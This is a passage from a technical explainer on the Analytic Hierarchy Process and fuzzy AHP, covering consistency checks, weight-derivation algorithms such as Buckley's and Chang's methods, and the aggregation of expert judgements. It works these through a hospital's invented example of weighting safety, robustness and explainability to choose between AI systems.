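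Because the CI is an average, a matrix can also pass with one severe contradiction in it. Ishizaka and Siraj give an example with five items, *a* to *e*, and a CR of 0.07. The decision-maker rates *a* as 4 times as important as *e*, and *b* as equal to *e*, which implies that *a* is 4 times as important as *b*. But the decision-maker also directly rates *b* as twice as important as *a*. The implied and direct ratios differ by a factor of eight. The resulting weights are 0.341 for *a* and 0.313 for *b*, so *a* ranks above *b*, contrary to the direct judgement.

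### Checking fuzzy judgements

A consistent matrix is harder to define when the judgements are triangular fuzzy numbers. The product of the judgements comparing A with B and B with C almost never exactly equals the judgement comparing A with C, because multiplication widens the triangles and no expert would give an equally vague direct judgement just to match. Analysts have several ways to deal with this.

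The easiest method is to calculate an ordinary CR from the middle value of each triangle. For the hospital this gives 0.004 again, since the middle values are her original answers. The check ignores the outer values, so an analyst could replace (2, 3, 4) with (1, 3, 9) and report the same CR, although the fuzzy weights would change.

Another way is to defuzzify the matrix first, for example by replacing each triangle with the average of its three numbers. This uses the outer values, but it can create inconsistency that the expert never expressed. The average of (2, 3, 4) is 3, while the average of its reciprocal, (1/4, 1/3, 1/2), is 0.361 instead of 0.333. The averaged matrix is therefore no longer reciprocal, as Saaty's derivation assumed it was. If the analyst averages every entry of the hospital's matrix separately, λmax rises to 3.108 and the CR to 0.103, just over the limit. Averaging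 only the upper half and taking reciprocals of the results avoids the problem. For this matrix, it gives the middle values again, because all three triangles above the diagonal are symmetrical.

Kubler and colleagues describe two conditions set by Gogus and Boucher (1998). The middle values must satisfy the ordinary consistency rule, and so must the geometric means of the outer values, √(l × u). An analyst can form a matrix from each and test both. The hospital's second matrix contains √8, √24 and √3, and because √8 × √3 = √24, it happens to be perfectly consistent. The second matrix is always reciprocal, and testing it can reveal lopsided triangles that the middle values don't show. But the test does not account for width. The triangles (2, 3, 4) and (1, 3, 8) have the same middle value and the same √(l × u), so they get the same result.

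Kubler and colleagues proposed a knowledge-based index that uses the whole triangle. For each pair of indicators, it compares the expert's direct judgement with the judgements implied by comparing both indicators with each of the others, and finds the ratio that belongs to all of these judgements to the highest degree. The index is the lowest of these degrees across all pairs. It ranges from 0, when the judgements for at least one pair have no ratio in common, to 1.

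In the hospital's matrix, the direct judgement of safety against explainability is (4, 5, 6), and the judgement implied by the comparisons with robustness is a fuzzy number from 2 to 12 with its peak at 6. A ratio of about 5.17 has a membership degree of 0.83 in both, and the index for the matrix is 0.83. If the expert had instead favoured explainability, with a judgement of (1/3, 1/2, 1), the direct and implied ranges wouldn't overlap and the index would be 0.

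A positive index guarantees that some perfectly consistent set of ordinary judgements lies within the expert's ranges. This is more meaningful than a CR for the middle values, and because the index depends on the worst pair, averaging can't hide one bad contradiction. Its weakness is that vagueness improves the score. On the wide scale, where "moderate" is (1, 3, 5), the index for the expert's original words is about 0.89 instead of 0.83. An analyst can make most matrices pass by widening every triangle. Kubler and colleagues also did not specify how high the index should be.

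By this index, 46% of 237 fuzzy matrices from 190 published studies were inconsistent. Inconsistency was much more common in larger matrices. The index was above 0 for 88% of matrices with three items, 43% of those with five and only 20% of those with ten or more. In the rest, no set of weights could satisfy all the ranges at once. These results suggest that many analysts skipped the consistency check or used a more lenient one.

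### Repairing an inconsistent matrix

Saaty and Tran's procedure for a high CR starts with the judgement whose ε is largest. The analyst works out which values would reduce the inconsistency and asks the expert whether she could accept one of them. If she can't, the analyst moves on to the judgement with the next-largest ε. If she won't change any of the judgements, they postpone the decision until she knows more.

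With only three indicators, the calculation can't identify which answer is mistaken. In the circular version of the hospital's matrix, each of the three answers differs from the ratio of the corresponding weights by the same factor, 2.29, and changing any one of them could make the matrix perfectly consistent.

| Answer changed | New value | Safety | Robustness | Explainability | Leading system |
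|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety against explainability | 6 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 | B |
| Safety against robustness | 1/4 | 0.143 | 0.571 | 0.286 | A |
| Robustness against explainability | 1/6 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | A |

All three repairs give a CR of 0, but each ranks a different indicator first. Only the expert can say which repair reflects her opinion. She may, for example, have misread the direction of the question about explainability.

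Many algorithms nevertheless change the entries without consulting the person who made the judgements. Maceika and colleagues reviewed 24 articles, mostly from 2023 to 2025, and found that automatic correction was the main approach. One evolutionary algorithm reduced the CR to below 0.0001. Maceika and colleagues object that such methods treat a person's judgements as noise and don't explain the changes, so the result can be mathematically consistent but no longer represent what the person meant. Ishizaka and Siraj cite two experiments in which people preferred the weights from their original, inconsistent matrix to those from the corrected one.

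Software can help an expert revise inconsistent judgements without changing them for her. Bozóki (2013), in *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold*, presents a way to find the smallest number of entries that need to change, intended for use while the decision-maker reviews the matrix. Ishizaka and Siraj prefer to check each answer as the expert enters it and warn her if it conflicts with earlier ones. Maceika and colleagues suggest that a language model could explain the conflict to her in ordinary language. The expert may still change an answer only because the program keeps flagging it. A study that reports a low CR should therefore also report how many judgements were changed to reach it, and who changed them.

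### Consistent judgements can still be wrong

An expert who answers "equal" to every question gets a CR of 0, whether she has thought hard about the indicators or just wants to finish early. Expert Choice, a company that Saaty co-founded to sell AHP software, warns in its help page *Inconsistency Ratio* that some people are "perfectly consistent but consistently wrong". It compares the ratio to body temperature, which can reveal a problem when it is high but can't confirm that a patient is healthy when it is normal.

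Saaty and Tran constructed an example in which the less consistent judgements give the better weights. Four items have true values of 12, 6, 1.33 and 1, so their true weights are 0.590, 0.295, 0.066 and 0.049. The ratio of the largest to the smallest is 12, which is outside the Saaty scale. A perfectly consistent set of judgements within the scale gives 0.581, 0.290, 0.065 and 0.065, which wrongly gives the last two items equal weights. The following judgements are inconsistent.

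| | 12 | 6 | 1.33 | 1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0.590 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1 | 6.75 | 6 | 0.295 |
| 1.33 | 1/9 | 0.148 | 1 | 2 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.049 |

The paper swaps the 6.75 and the 6 in the second row, but the matrix is reciprocal only in the order shown here. Four of the six judgements are clearly wrong. For example, the first item is twice the second, but the matrix has it as three times. The matrix has a consistency ratio of 0.06, and the weights are exactly right because the errors happen to cancel.

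Nobody choosing from verbal phrases would give a judgement of 6.75, and errors that cancel out this closely must be rare. The example shows only that lowering the CR can make weights less accurate. Saaty and Tran used it in a broader argument against fuzzy numbers, but the example applies equally to ordinary AHP and to any automatic repair of judgements.

There is little evidence on how well the CR tracks the quality of weights in general. Maceika and colleagues report simulations by Sato and Tan (2023), who found no significant correlation between the CR and how well the weights fitted people's perceptions. The CR also covers only one matrix at a time, so two experts can each have a CR of 0 and still disagree on every comparison.

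### Weights that contradict the order of the judgements

Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, proposed a more direct test of whether weights are consistent with an expert's answers, called the condition of order preservation. If the expert prefers one item to another, the preferred item should have the higher weight. And if she prefers a to b more strongly than c to d, the ratio of a's weight to b's should be larger than the ratio of c's to d's.

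Bana e Costa and Vansnick found that eigenvector weights can break the condition at a CR well under 0.10, even when other weights would satisfy it. One example, with a CR of 0.08, is the comparison of seven countries' wealth that Saaty had used to defend his scale. The United States scores 4 against the Soviet Union, and Japan scores 3 against France, so the ratio of weights should be larger for the first pair. The eigenvector gives 1.86 for the first pair and 2.37 for the second. Bana e Costa and Vansnick counted five such violations in this matrix and found a set of weights without any. The geometric mean also breaks the condition here, giving 1.80 and 2.40.

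In another of their examples, no weights can satisfy the condition. The judgements require w₁/w₃ to be greater than w₂/w₄, and w₃/w₄ to be greater than w₁/w₂. Multiplying these gives w₁/w₄ > w₁/w₄, which is impossible. Yet this matrix has a CR of only 0.03, lower than in any of their examples where suitable weights exist. The CR is therefore a bad guide to whether weights can respect the expert's ordering.

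According to Ishizaka and Siraj, Wang and colleagues defended AHP in 2009 by arguing that the violations come from inconsistent judgements in the matrix, not from the eigenvector. *When is the condition of order preservation met?* (2018) proves that they can't occur in a fully consistent matrix. Garuti, answering a different critic, argued that the CR assesses the matrix as a whole and is not meant to validate any single comparison. Both points are fair, but they don't explain why a method should return weights that contradict the expert when there are others that agree with her. Saaty's limit also encourages analysts to treat a slightly inconsistent matrix as good enough.

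*Satisfaction of the Condition of Order Preservation* (Mazurek and Kułakowski, 2019) estimated how often the violations occur. Its simulation generated random weights, built a consistent matrix from them, and multiplied each judgement by a random error. Among matrices with a CI below 0.10, the weights reversed about 10% of the stated preferences and broke about 4% of the conditions on strength. The eigenvector and the geometric mean performed almost equally well. These rates may be too high for real experts, because the simulation counted even a judgement of 1.05 as a preference, whereas the smallest preference on the Saaty scale is 2.

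An analyst can check the condition in a few minutes by listing the judgements beside the ratios of the weights. The hospital's expert gave answers of 5, 3 and 2, and the corresponding ratios are 5.31, 2.82 and 1.88, so her weights keep the order of her answers. If they hadn't, the analyst could have shown her which two answers conflicted, which is more useful to her than knowing that her CR was 0.07.

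## Calculating weights from fuzzy comparisons

The hospital's fuzzy matrix contains ranges, but a weighted sum needs a single weight for each indicator. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate these weights from the ranges, and the results can be very different. Buckley's geometric mean method and Chang's extent analysis are two of the most widely used. From the same three answers, Buckley's method gives explainability a weight of 0.129 and Chang's gives it 0.

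A shortcut makes it easier to see what such differences mean for the hospital. System B scores 0.2 more than system A on safety and 0.3 less on each of the other two indicators. Since the weights add up to 1,

B's lead = 0.5 × (weight of safety) − 0.3

B therefore wins if safety has a weight above 0.6, and A wins if it is lower.

### Buckley's geometric mean method

Buckley's method repeats the steps of the ordinary geometric mean method with fuzzy numbers. *Performance Evaluation of Magnitude-Based Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process (MFAHP) Method* (Tezel and Kınay, 2023) describes the version analysts usually apply, which uses triangular fuzzy numbers.

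The analyst starts by finding the geometric mean of each row, separately for the lower, middle and upper values. Safety's row contains (1, 1, 1), (2, 3, 4) and (4, 5, 6). Its lower mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2. Its middle mean is 2.466, as before, and its upper mean is the cube root of 1 × 4 × 6, which is 2.884.

The next step is to divide each row mean by the total of all three. Taking a reciprocal swaps the ends of a triangle, so safety's lower weight is its lower mean divided by the upper total (2/4.659 = 0.429), and its upper weight is its upper mean divided by the lower total (2.884/3.012 = 0.958).

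| | Row mean | Fuzzy weight | Centroid | Final weight | Ordinary AHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | (2.000, 2.466, 2.884) | (0.429, 0.648, 0.958) | 0.678 | 0.637 | 0.648 |
| Robustness | (0.630, 0.874, 1.145) | (0.135, 0.230, 0.380) | 0.248 | 0.233 | 0.230 |
| Explainability | (0.382, 0.464, 0.630) | (0.082, 0.122, 0.209) | 0.138 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| Total | (3.012, 3.804, 4.659) | | 1.064 | 1 | 1 |

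The analyst then defuzzifies each weight, usually by taking its centroid, (l + m + u)/3, which is the horizontal position of the triangle's centre of gravity. The three centroids add up to 1.064, so the analyst divides each by that total to get the final weights.

These weights are close to those from ordinary AHP, and B still ranks first, although its lead falls from 0.024 to 0.019. Safety loses a little weight because the scale makes small ratios proportionally vaguer than large ones. The triangles for robustness and explainability therefore stretch further above their peaks, relative to their size, than the triangle for safety does. The centroid counts that stretch as extra weight, even though the expert never said that robustness or explainability deserved more.

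### One comparison with two values

The fuzzy weight of safety runs from 0.429 to 0.958, but no set of answers within the expert's ranges would produce a weight near either end. The upper limit is safety's upper row mean, 2.884, divided by 3.012, and this division uses two different values for the same comparison. The 2.884 assumes that safety is 4 times as important as robustness, while the 3.012 includes safety's lower row mean, 2, which assumes that safety is only twice as important.

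Ahmed and Kilic, in *Comparison of Fuzzy Extent Analysis Technique and its Extensions*, describe a partial correction by Wang, Elhag and Hua (2006), which uses the same value for a row in the numerator and the denominator. They apply it to row sums, but it works equally well for row means. The upper limit for safety becomes 2.884/(2.884 + 0.630 + 0.382) = 0.740. This calculation is still inconsistent, because 0.630 is based on robustness and explainability being equally important, while 0.382 is based on robustness being three times as important.

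Krejčí, Pavlačka and Talašová (2017), in *A fuzzy extension of Analytic Hierarchy Process*, removed the conflict with constrained fuzzy arithmetic. They treat a fuzzy matrix as a collection of ordinary matrices, where each comparison has a single value and its mirror entry is the exact reciprocal. A fuzzy weight ranges from the lowest to the highest weight that any of these matrices gives.

The hospital's weight for safety is lowest when safety is 2 times as important as robustness and 4 times as important as explainability, and robustness is 3 times as important as explainability. The geometric means of the comparison matrix with these ratios give safety a weight of 0.558. The highest possible weight is 0.710, when the three ratios are 4, 6 and 1.

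| | Standard arithmetic | Partial correction | Constrained arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.429 to 0.958 | 0.530 to 0.740 | 0.558 to 0.710 |
| Robustness | 0.135 to 0.380 | 0.152 to 0.325 | 0.155 to 0.320 |
| Explainability | 0.082 to 0.209 | 0.087 to 0.193 | 0.091 to 0.184 |

Standard arithmetic makes the range for safety about three and a half times as wide as the judgements allow. An analyst who reported that range to the hospital would greatly overstate the expert's uncertainty. In a doctoral thesis, Krejčí makes the same criticism of fuzzy extensions of other pairwise comparison methods. The correction is easy to use because Caha has built it into FuzzyAHP, a package for the statistical language R.

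Constrained arithmetic hardly changes the final weights. Taking the centroids of the constrained triangles and renormalising gives 0.635, 0.233 and 0.132, compared with 0.637, 0.233 and 0.129 from standard arithmetic. Constrained arithmetic is therefore most useful to an analyst who intends to report the ranges. The ranges are worth reporting here because the one for safety includes 0.6. A table of final weights would show only that B wins, although the expert's stated doubts allow any result from a lead of 0.021 for A to a lead of 0.055 for B.

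### The choice of defuzzification

The centroid is one of many ways to turn a triangle into a number. The analyst could also take the middle value, which for Buckley's method gives the same weights as ordinary AHP. Tezel and Kınay prefer the magnitude, (l + 10m + u)/12, a compromise that gives the middle value much more influence than the ends. For the hospital's fuzzy weights from standard arithmetic, the magnitude gives safety a final weight of 0.645, between the centroid's 0.637 and the middle value's 0.648.

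When weights are close together, this choice can change their order. Suppose an expert calls privacy and fairness equally important, and rates privacy 2 and fairness 3 against speed. The analyst lists privacy first and uses the wide scale described earlier, on which "equal" is (1, 1, 3), 2 is (1, 2, 4) and 3 is (1, 3, 5). Buckley's method then gives the following weights.

| Defuzzification | Privacy | Fairness | Speed |
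|---|---|---|---|
| Middle value | 0.387 | 0.443 | 0.169 |
| Magnitude | 0.404 | 0.421 | 0.175 |
| Centroid | 0.442 | 0.368 | 0.190 |

The expert rated fairness equal to privacy, and further ahead of speed than privacy was, so fairness should presumably rank first. It does under the middle-value and magnitude rules, but privacy ranks first under the centroid rule. This happens because the triangle for "equal" is lopsided in favour of whichever indicator the analyst lists first, and the centroid gives the triangle's long upper side as much influence as its peak. If the analyst had listed fairness first, it would have ranked first under all three rules.

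This example exaggerates the centroid's distortion because it uses a poor scale. The distortion is usually smaller on a scale with symmetrical triangles, but it doesn't disappear, because reciprocals are always lopsided. An analyst can check for the problem by defuzzifying in two ways and seeing whether the order stays the same.

### Chang's extent analysis

Chang proposed a different method in *Applications of the extent analysis method on fuzzy AHP* (1996). The method is popular because it is simple and produces single-number weights without a separate defuzzification step. *Dealing with the problem of null weights and scores* (Lima-Junior and Carpinetti, 2019) cites a review of 190 publications in which 57% of the applications used Chang's method.

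The method begins by adding up each row instead of taking its geometric mean. Safety's row adds up to (7, 9, 11) and the whole matrix to (10.75, 14.03, 17.75). Dividing the row sum by the total, with the total's lower and upper limits swapped as before, gives the row's "synthetic extent", which for safety is (0.394, 0.641, 1.023). In another instance of the double-value problem, the upper limit exceeds 1, the most weight any indicator can have.

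The results so far are reasonable, since the middle values of the extents (0.641, 0.238 and 0.121) are very close to the weights from ordinary AHP. The problems arise in the next two steps.

Chang compares the extents in pairs and calculates the degree of possibility that one is at least as large as another. If its peak is at least as high, the degree is 1. If the two triangles don't overlap, the degree for the smaller one is 0. Otherwise, it is the height at which the sides of the triangles cross. For a smaller extent (l₂, m₂, u₂) and a larger one (l₁, m₁, u₁), that height is

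V = (u₂ − l₁)/[(u₂ − m₂) + (m₁ − l₁)]

V for robustness against safety is (0.419 − 0.394)/[(0.419 − 0.238) + (0.641 − 0.394)], which is 0.057 when calculated from the unrounded extents. Explainability's extent ends at 0.209, below the start of safety's at 0.394, so V for explainability against safety is 0.

Each indicator then keeps only the lowest of its degrees, and dividing these minimums by their total gives the weights.

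| | Synthetic extent | Degrees of possibility | Minimum | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | (0.394, 0.641, 1.023) | 1 against both | 1 | 0.946 |
| Robustness | (0.127, 0.238, 0.419) | 0.057 against safety, 1 against explainability | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| Explainability | (0.085, 0.121, 0.209) | 0 against safety, 0.415 against robustness | 0 | 0 |

Explainability now has a weight of zero, so a system could score 0 on it without losing anything. The expert had said that safety was about five times as important as explainability, and at most six times. The weights also make safety almost 18 times as important as robustness, although the highest ratio she allowed was 4. B's lead grows from 0.024 to 0.173, which makes a close decision look easy.

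### Why indicators disappear

The degree of possibility shows which of two fuzzy numbers is larger, but not by how much. An indicator with a tenth of safety's importance and one with a quarter can both get a degree of 0 when compared with safety, because neither triangle overlaps safety's. Since the method then takes each indicator's minimum degree, a single 0 removes an indicator, however well it does in the other comparisons.

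Strangely, extent analysis also produces more extreme weights when an expert is more certain, because narrower triangles overlap less. If the hospital's expert were completely certain of her answers, the triangles would have no width and safety would receive all the weight. If the analyst converted her original words with the wide scale, the weights would be 0.624, 0.334 and 0.042, and explainability would count in the evaluation again even though the expert had not changed her mind.

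Wang, Luo and Hua (2008), in *On the extent analysis method for fuzzy AHP and its applications*, used numerical examples to show that extent analysis can't recover the true weights from a fuzzy matrix and may assign a weight of zero. They concluded that analysts shouldn't use it to estimate weights. Lima-Junior and Carpinetti give an example with two indicators and perfectly consistent judgements. They built the matrix from true weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each with a spread of 0.05, and extent analysis returned 1 and 0. The method can also distort weights without setting any to zero. In another of their cases, the true weights were 0.55 and 0.45, but the extents they report give weights of about 0.67 and 0.33.

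Zero scores can also appear lower in the hierarchy if experts compare the systems themselves in pairs. In Lima-Junior and Carpinetti's example with five criteria and five options, one criterion received a weight of 0, and three options scored 0 on at least one criterion. They point out that these zeros may have affected the final ranking.

### Repairing extent analysis

Wang, Luo and Hua proposed the corrected normalisation described above, which keeps the extents within sensible limits. It doesn't prevent zero weights and can produce more of them, because it makes the triangles narrower. For the hospital, safety's extent then starts at 0.509 and robustness's ends at 0.346, so the two no longer overlap and robustness also gets a weight of zero.

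Other repairs replace one of the later steps. Lima-Junior and colleagues suggested averaging each indicator's degrees of possibility instead of taking the minimum. In 2015, Ahmed and Kılıç replaced the degrees of possibility with the centroids of the extents. The choice of method affects the weights calculated from the hospital's judgements.

| Procedure | Safety | Robustness | Explainability | Leading system |
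|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original extent analysis | 0.946 | 0.054 | 0 | B |
| Corrected normalisation | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Average instead of minimum | 0.576 | 0.304 | 0.120 | A |
| Centroids of the extents | 0.632 | 0.240 | 0.127 | B |

Lima-Junior and Carpinetti tested these ideas on 12 sets of known weights, with two to five indicators. Taking centroids avoided zeros in every case and, with Chang's original normalisation, came closest to the true weights overall. Averaging the degrees of possibility produced larger errors overall than the original method and did not always prevent zeros. With two indicators there is only one degree to average, so true weights of 0.7 and 0.3 still became 1 and 0.

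They preferred Chang's normalisation to the corrected one partly because the corrected one sometimes gave the same weight to indicators whose true weights differed. In one case, indicators with true weights of 0.15 and 0.20 both came out at 0.2002 before the final normalisation. This looks like a rounding effect in the software, because the centroids calculated directly from their published extents are 0.174 and 0.225. Their evidence for taking centroids is much stronger than their evidence against the corrected normalisation.

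Without the degrees of possibility, little of extent analysis remains. The repaired method sums each row, divides each sum by the total and defuzzifies the results, which is Buckley's method with sums in place of geometric means.

### Least squares and optimisation

Van Laarhoven and Pedrycz's original fuzzy AHP looks for the weights that fit the judgements best. With ordinary numbers, it chooses the weights that minimise the sum over all pairs of

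(ln aᵢⱼ − ln wᵢ + ln wⱼ)²

Logarithmic least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between the logarithm of each judgement and the logarithm of the ratio of weights it should match. For a complete matrix from one expert, this gives the same weights as the geometric mean. But least squares also works when some judgements are missing or several experts have judged the same pair, because the sum includes whichever judgements exist.

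The fuzzy version solves separate equations for the lower, middle and upper values, and the difficulty is making the results add up properly. Ahmed (2019), in *Computing with Words*, reports that the original normalisation produces weights that no longer minimise the sum, and that Boender and colleagues corrected this in 1989, but that Wang, Elhag and Hua later found an example in which the lower, middle and upper values came out in the wrong order.

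The hospital's matrix is another such example. With Boender's normalisation, the fuzzy weight of safety is (0.635, 0.648, 0.635). Its most plausible value is higher than its supposed maximum, so it isn't a triangular fuzzy number. The values within the weights for robustness, (0.159, 0.230, 0.318), and explainability, (0.106, 0.122, 0.159), are in the right order.

Wang, Elhag and Hua minimised the sum subject to constraints that keep the three values of each triangle in order and the weights properly normalised. This removes the fault but requires nonlinear optimisation software, whereas an analyst can work through Buckley's method in a spreadsheet.

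Other optimisation methods calculate single-number weights directly. One is the fuzzy programming approach that Mikhailov introduced in 2000, which Vinogradova-Zinkevič cites. Its version for triangular judgements measures the degree to which each ratio of weights belongs to the expert's corresponding judgement, and chooses the weights that maximise the lowest of these degrees. For the hospital, the best weights are 0.646, 0.229 and 0.125. Their ratios are 2.83, 5.17 and 1.83, and each has a membership degree of 0.83, which equals the knowledge-based consistency index for the matrix. The analyst therefore gets the weights and a check on the judgements from one calculation, without choosing a defuzzification rule.

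Csutora and Buckley's Lambda-Max method (2001) extends Saaty's eigenvector to fuzzy judgements instead.

### How the algorithms compare

Ahmed's thesis compared nine fuzzy algorithms on 624 simulated matrices with 3, 7, 11 or 15 items. To make each matrix, he generated random weights, calculated their ratios, added random inconsistency and turned every entry into a triangular fuzzy number. All the matrices had a consistency ratio below 0.10.

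He scored each set of weights with a compatibility index, which is the average, over the whole matrix, of aᵢⱼ × wⱼ/wᵢ, the ε that Saaty and Tran used to find inconsistent judgements. An index of 1 means that the weights reproduce the judgements perfectly, and higher values mean a worse fit.

| Algorithm | Average index |
|---|---|
| Reciprocals of the column sums | 1.060 |
| Least squares, Boender's normalisation | 1.062 |
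| Buckley's geometric mean | 1.067 |
| Least squares, original normalisation | 1.067 |
| Row sums with centroids | 1.108 |
| Extent analysis, original | 1.238 |
| Extent analysis, corrected normalisation | 1.307 |

The top-ranked algorithm uses the fact that each column of a consistent matrix adds up to the reciprocal of the corresponding item's weight. The differences among the top four algorithms were not statistically significant. Buckley's method did best on matrices with three items, and Boender's on those with 11 or 15.

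Both forms of extent analysis did much worse. The thesis's abstract calls Chang's original the worst performer, but the version with corrected normalisation had worse averages, as the hospital example would suggest. These averages may understate the error of extent analysis, since a weight of exactly 0 would make the index infinite. Extent analysis was also the only approach that improved as the triangles became wider. Ahmed advises anyone who has to use it to choose wide triangles, but that means overstating the expert's uncertainty to compensate for a fault in the algorithm.

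The index measures how well weights fit the matrix, not how close they are to the true weights. Ahmed and Kilic (2016), in *Fuzzy Extent Analysis*, used 600 simulated matrices to measure errors against the true weights. They calculated the synthetic extents and compared ways of turning them into single numbers. The middle value was the most accurate in almost all conditions, ahead of the centroid, and the degree of possibility was the least accurate.

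The simulation's design partly explains why the middle value performed best. The researchers placed each triangle's peak at the true ratio and its ends at equal distances on either side before adding random errors, so the ends contained no extra information about the weights. With real experts, a lopsided triangle might reflect something they know. The poor result for the degree of possibility is more convincing because it agrees with the algebra and the worked examples.

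Results from published decision problems support the same conclusion. Tezel and Kınay recalculated problems from journal articles with three methods: Buckley's method, Wang, Elhag and Hua's optimisation, and their own method, which combines row sums, the corrected normalisation and the magnitude. They found no statistically significant differences between the three. An analyst can reasonably choose among these methods for convenience, but cannot reasonably choose extent analysis on that basis.

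### Complementary matrices

Some papers use the name fuzzy AHP for a method without triangles or ranges. In a complementary matrix, also called a fuzzy judgement matrix, each entry is a single number between 0 and 1, and mirror entries add up to 1:

rᵢⱼ + rⱼᵢ = 1

The entry rᵢⱼ is the degree to which indicator i is more important than indicator j. The relation is fuzzy because it can hold partly, but rᵢⱼ doesn't measure how sure the expert is. An entry of 0.5 means equal importance, and a common scale runs from 0.1 to 0.9. For the comparisons to be consistent, rᵢₖ should equal rᵢⱼ + rⱼₖ − 0.5, which is an additive condition instead of a multiplicative one.

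A widely used formula for the weights is

wᵢ = (rᵢ₁ + rᵢ₂ + … + rᵢₙ + n/2 − 1)/[n(n − 1)]

The hospital expert's answers of 3, 5 and 2 become 0.6, 0.7 and 0.55 on a scale where 0.6 means moderately more important and 0.7 means strongly more important.

| | Safety | Robustness | Explainability | Row sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.80 | 0.383 |
| Robustness | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.325 |
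| Explainability | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.292 |

The same opinions now give nearly equal weights, and system A wins by 0.108. The formula limits how far apart the weights can be. With three indicators on this scale, weights can only range from 0.2 to 0.467. The weight of safety therefore can't reach the 0.6 that system B needs, even if the expert considers safety extremely more important than both of the other indicators. With ten indicators, every weight must be between 0.06 and 0.14.

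Reading rᵢⱼ/rⱼᵢ as the ratio of the two weights avoids this compression. A 3 on the Saaty scale then becomes 0.75, because 0.75/0.25 = 3. The expert's answers become 0.75, 0.833 and 0.667, and converting them back into ratios gives the ordinary AHP weights of 0.648, 0.230 and 0.122. The two readings of the entries need different scales and formulas. If a study's method is described only as fuzzy AHP, readers cannot tell which reading it followed, or whether it used triangular fuzzy numbers at all. The matrix usually shows whether it did, since mirror entries add up to 1 in a complementary matrix and are reciprocals in the methods based on Saaty's.

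## Combining experts, and how far the result depends on them

So far the hospital has relied on one expert. Researchers more often ask several experts to each fill in a comparison matrix, then combine their answers.

Suppose the hospital recruits two more experts. The first expert still rates safety 3 against robustness, the second answers 5, and the third answers 1/3 because he considers robustness three times as important as safety. To keep the example small, all three give the original answers to the other two comparisons, 5 for safety against explainability and 2 for robustness against explainability.

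### Merging judgements or averaging weights

An analyst can merge the three answers for each pair into one judgement and calculate weights from the merged matrix, or calculate each expert's weights separately and average them. Analysts usually merge judgements by taking their geometric mean, which for 3, 5 and 1/3 is the cube root of 5, or 1.71.

| | Safety against robustness | Safety | Robustness | Explainability |
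|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 3 | 0.648 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Second expert | 5 | 0.709 | 0.179 | 0.113 |
| Third expert | 1/3 | 0.342 | 0.524 | 0.134 |
| Merged judgements | 1.71 | 0.574 | 0.296 | 0.130 |
| Arithmetic average of the weights | | 0.566 | 0.311 | 0.123 |

Taking the geometric average of the three sets of weights and rescaling it to add up to 1 would give the same result as merging the judgements. This is true for any panel if the weights come from row geometric means, because the result is the same whether the analyst multiplies across the row or across the experts first. The practical choice is therefore between a geometric and an arithmetic average.

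Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argue that how to combine experts' judgements depends on the group. The analyst can merge the judgements before calculating weights if colleagues set aside their own preferences for the good of an organisation, because they then act like one person. If people have different values and speak for themselves, the analyst should calculate each person's weights separately and then average them.

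Merging experts' judgements can overturn a preference they all share. In an example from Forman and Peniwati, three people compare two options on three equally important criteria, and each prefers the second option overall. But on one criterion, one person favours the first option by 99 to 1, which outweighs the other two, who favour the second by 2 to 1. A different person holds the extreme view on the next criterion, and the merged judgements put the first option ahead overall.

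Averaging each person's final scores for the options avoids this problem. But in an AI evaluation with fixed test scores, the indicator weights are averaged instead, and a geometric average of those can still overturn a unanimous preference. Suppose two experts weight safety, robustness and explainability in the ratios 8:1:4 and 1:8:4. One system beats another by 0.1 on both safety and robustness but loses by 0.2 on explainability. It is ahead by 0.008 under either expert's weights but behind by 0.024 under their geometric average, because one expert gives safety very little weight and the other gives robustness very little. An arithmetic average of weights can never overturn a ranking all the experts share, so it is safer for a panel whose members have different values.

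### Why merged judgements need the geometric mean

Saaty and the mathematician János Aczél worked out which rules for merging judgements meet four conditions:

- Each expert's influence on the result can be separated from the others'.
- If all the experts give the same answer, the group's answer is the same.
- If every expert's ratio doubles, the group's ratio doubles too.
- Reversing the question turns the group's answer into its reciprocal.

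They proved that the first three conditions allow only the geometric mean and a family of power means, which includes the arithmetic mean. The fourth rules out all of these except the geometric mean.

The panel's answers show why the fourth condition matters. The arithmetic mean of 3, 5 and 1/3 is 2.78, so safety appears much more important than robustness. If the analyst had asked about robustness against safety, the same experts would have answered 1/3, 1/5 and 3. Their mean is 1.18, which makes robustness slightly more important.

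Saaty and Özdemir (2015) give another argument for the geometric mean in *How Many Judges Should There Be in a Group*. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can combine people's rankings into a group ranking while satisfying four reasonable conditions. Saaty and Luis Vargas showed that the geometric mean satisfies versions of these conditions if people also say how strongly they prefer each option. But this assumes that a 3 from one expert means the same as a 3 from another, which Ishizaka and Nguyen's calibration experiment, described earlier, gives reason to doubt.

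The geometric mean also gives more influence to experts who choose extreme numbers. A single answer of 1/9 cancels out two answers of 3, so an expert who likes strong words, or who wants a particular system to win, can change the result substantially.

### One expert can change the winner

The hospital now has to choose between two other systems, X and Y, with these invented scores.

| | Safety | Robustness | Explainability |
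|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| System Y | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Explainability makes no difference to the result, because the two systems have the same score. X gains 0.08 from each unit of weight on safety and loses 0.20 from each unit on robustness:

X's lead = 0.08 × (weight of safety) − 0.20 × (weight of robustness)

X therefore ranks first only if the weight on safety is more than 2.5 times the weight on robustness (0.20/0.08). That threshold depends on both the systems and how the testers scaled the scores.

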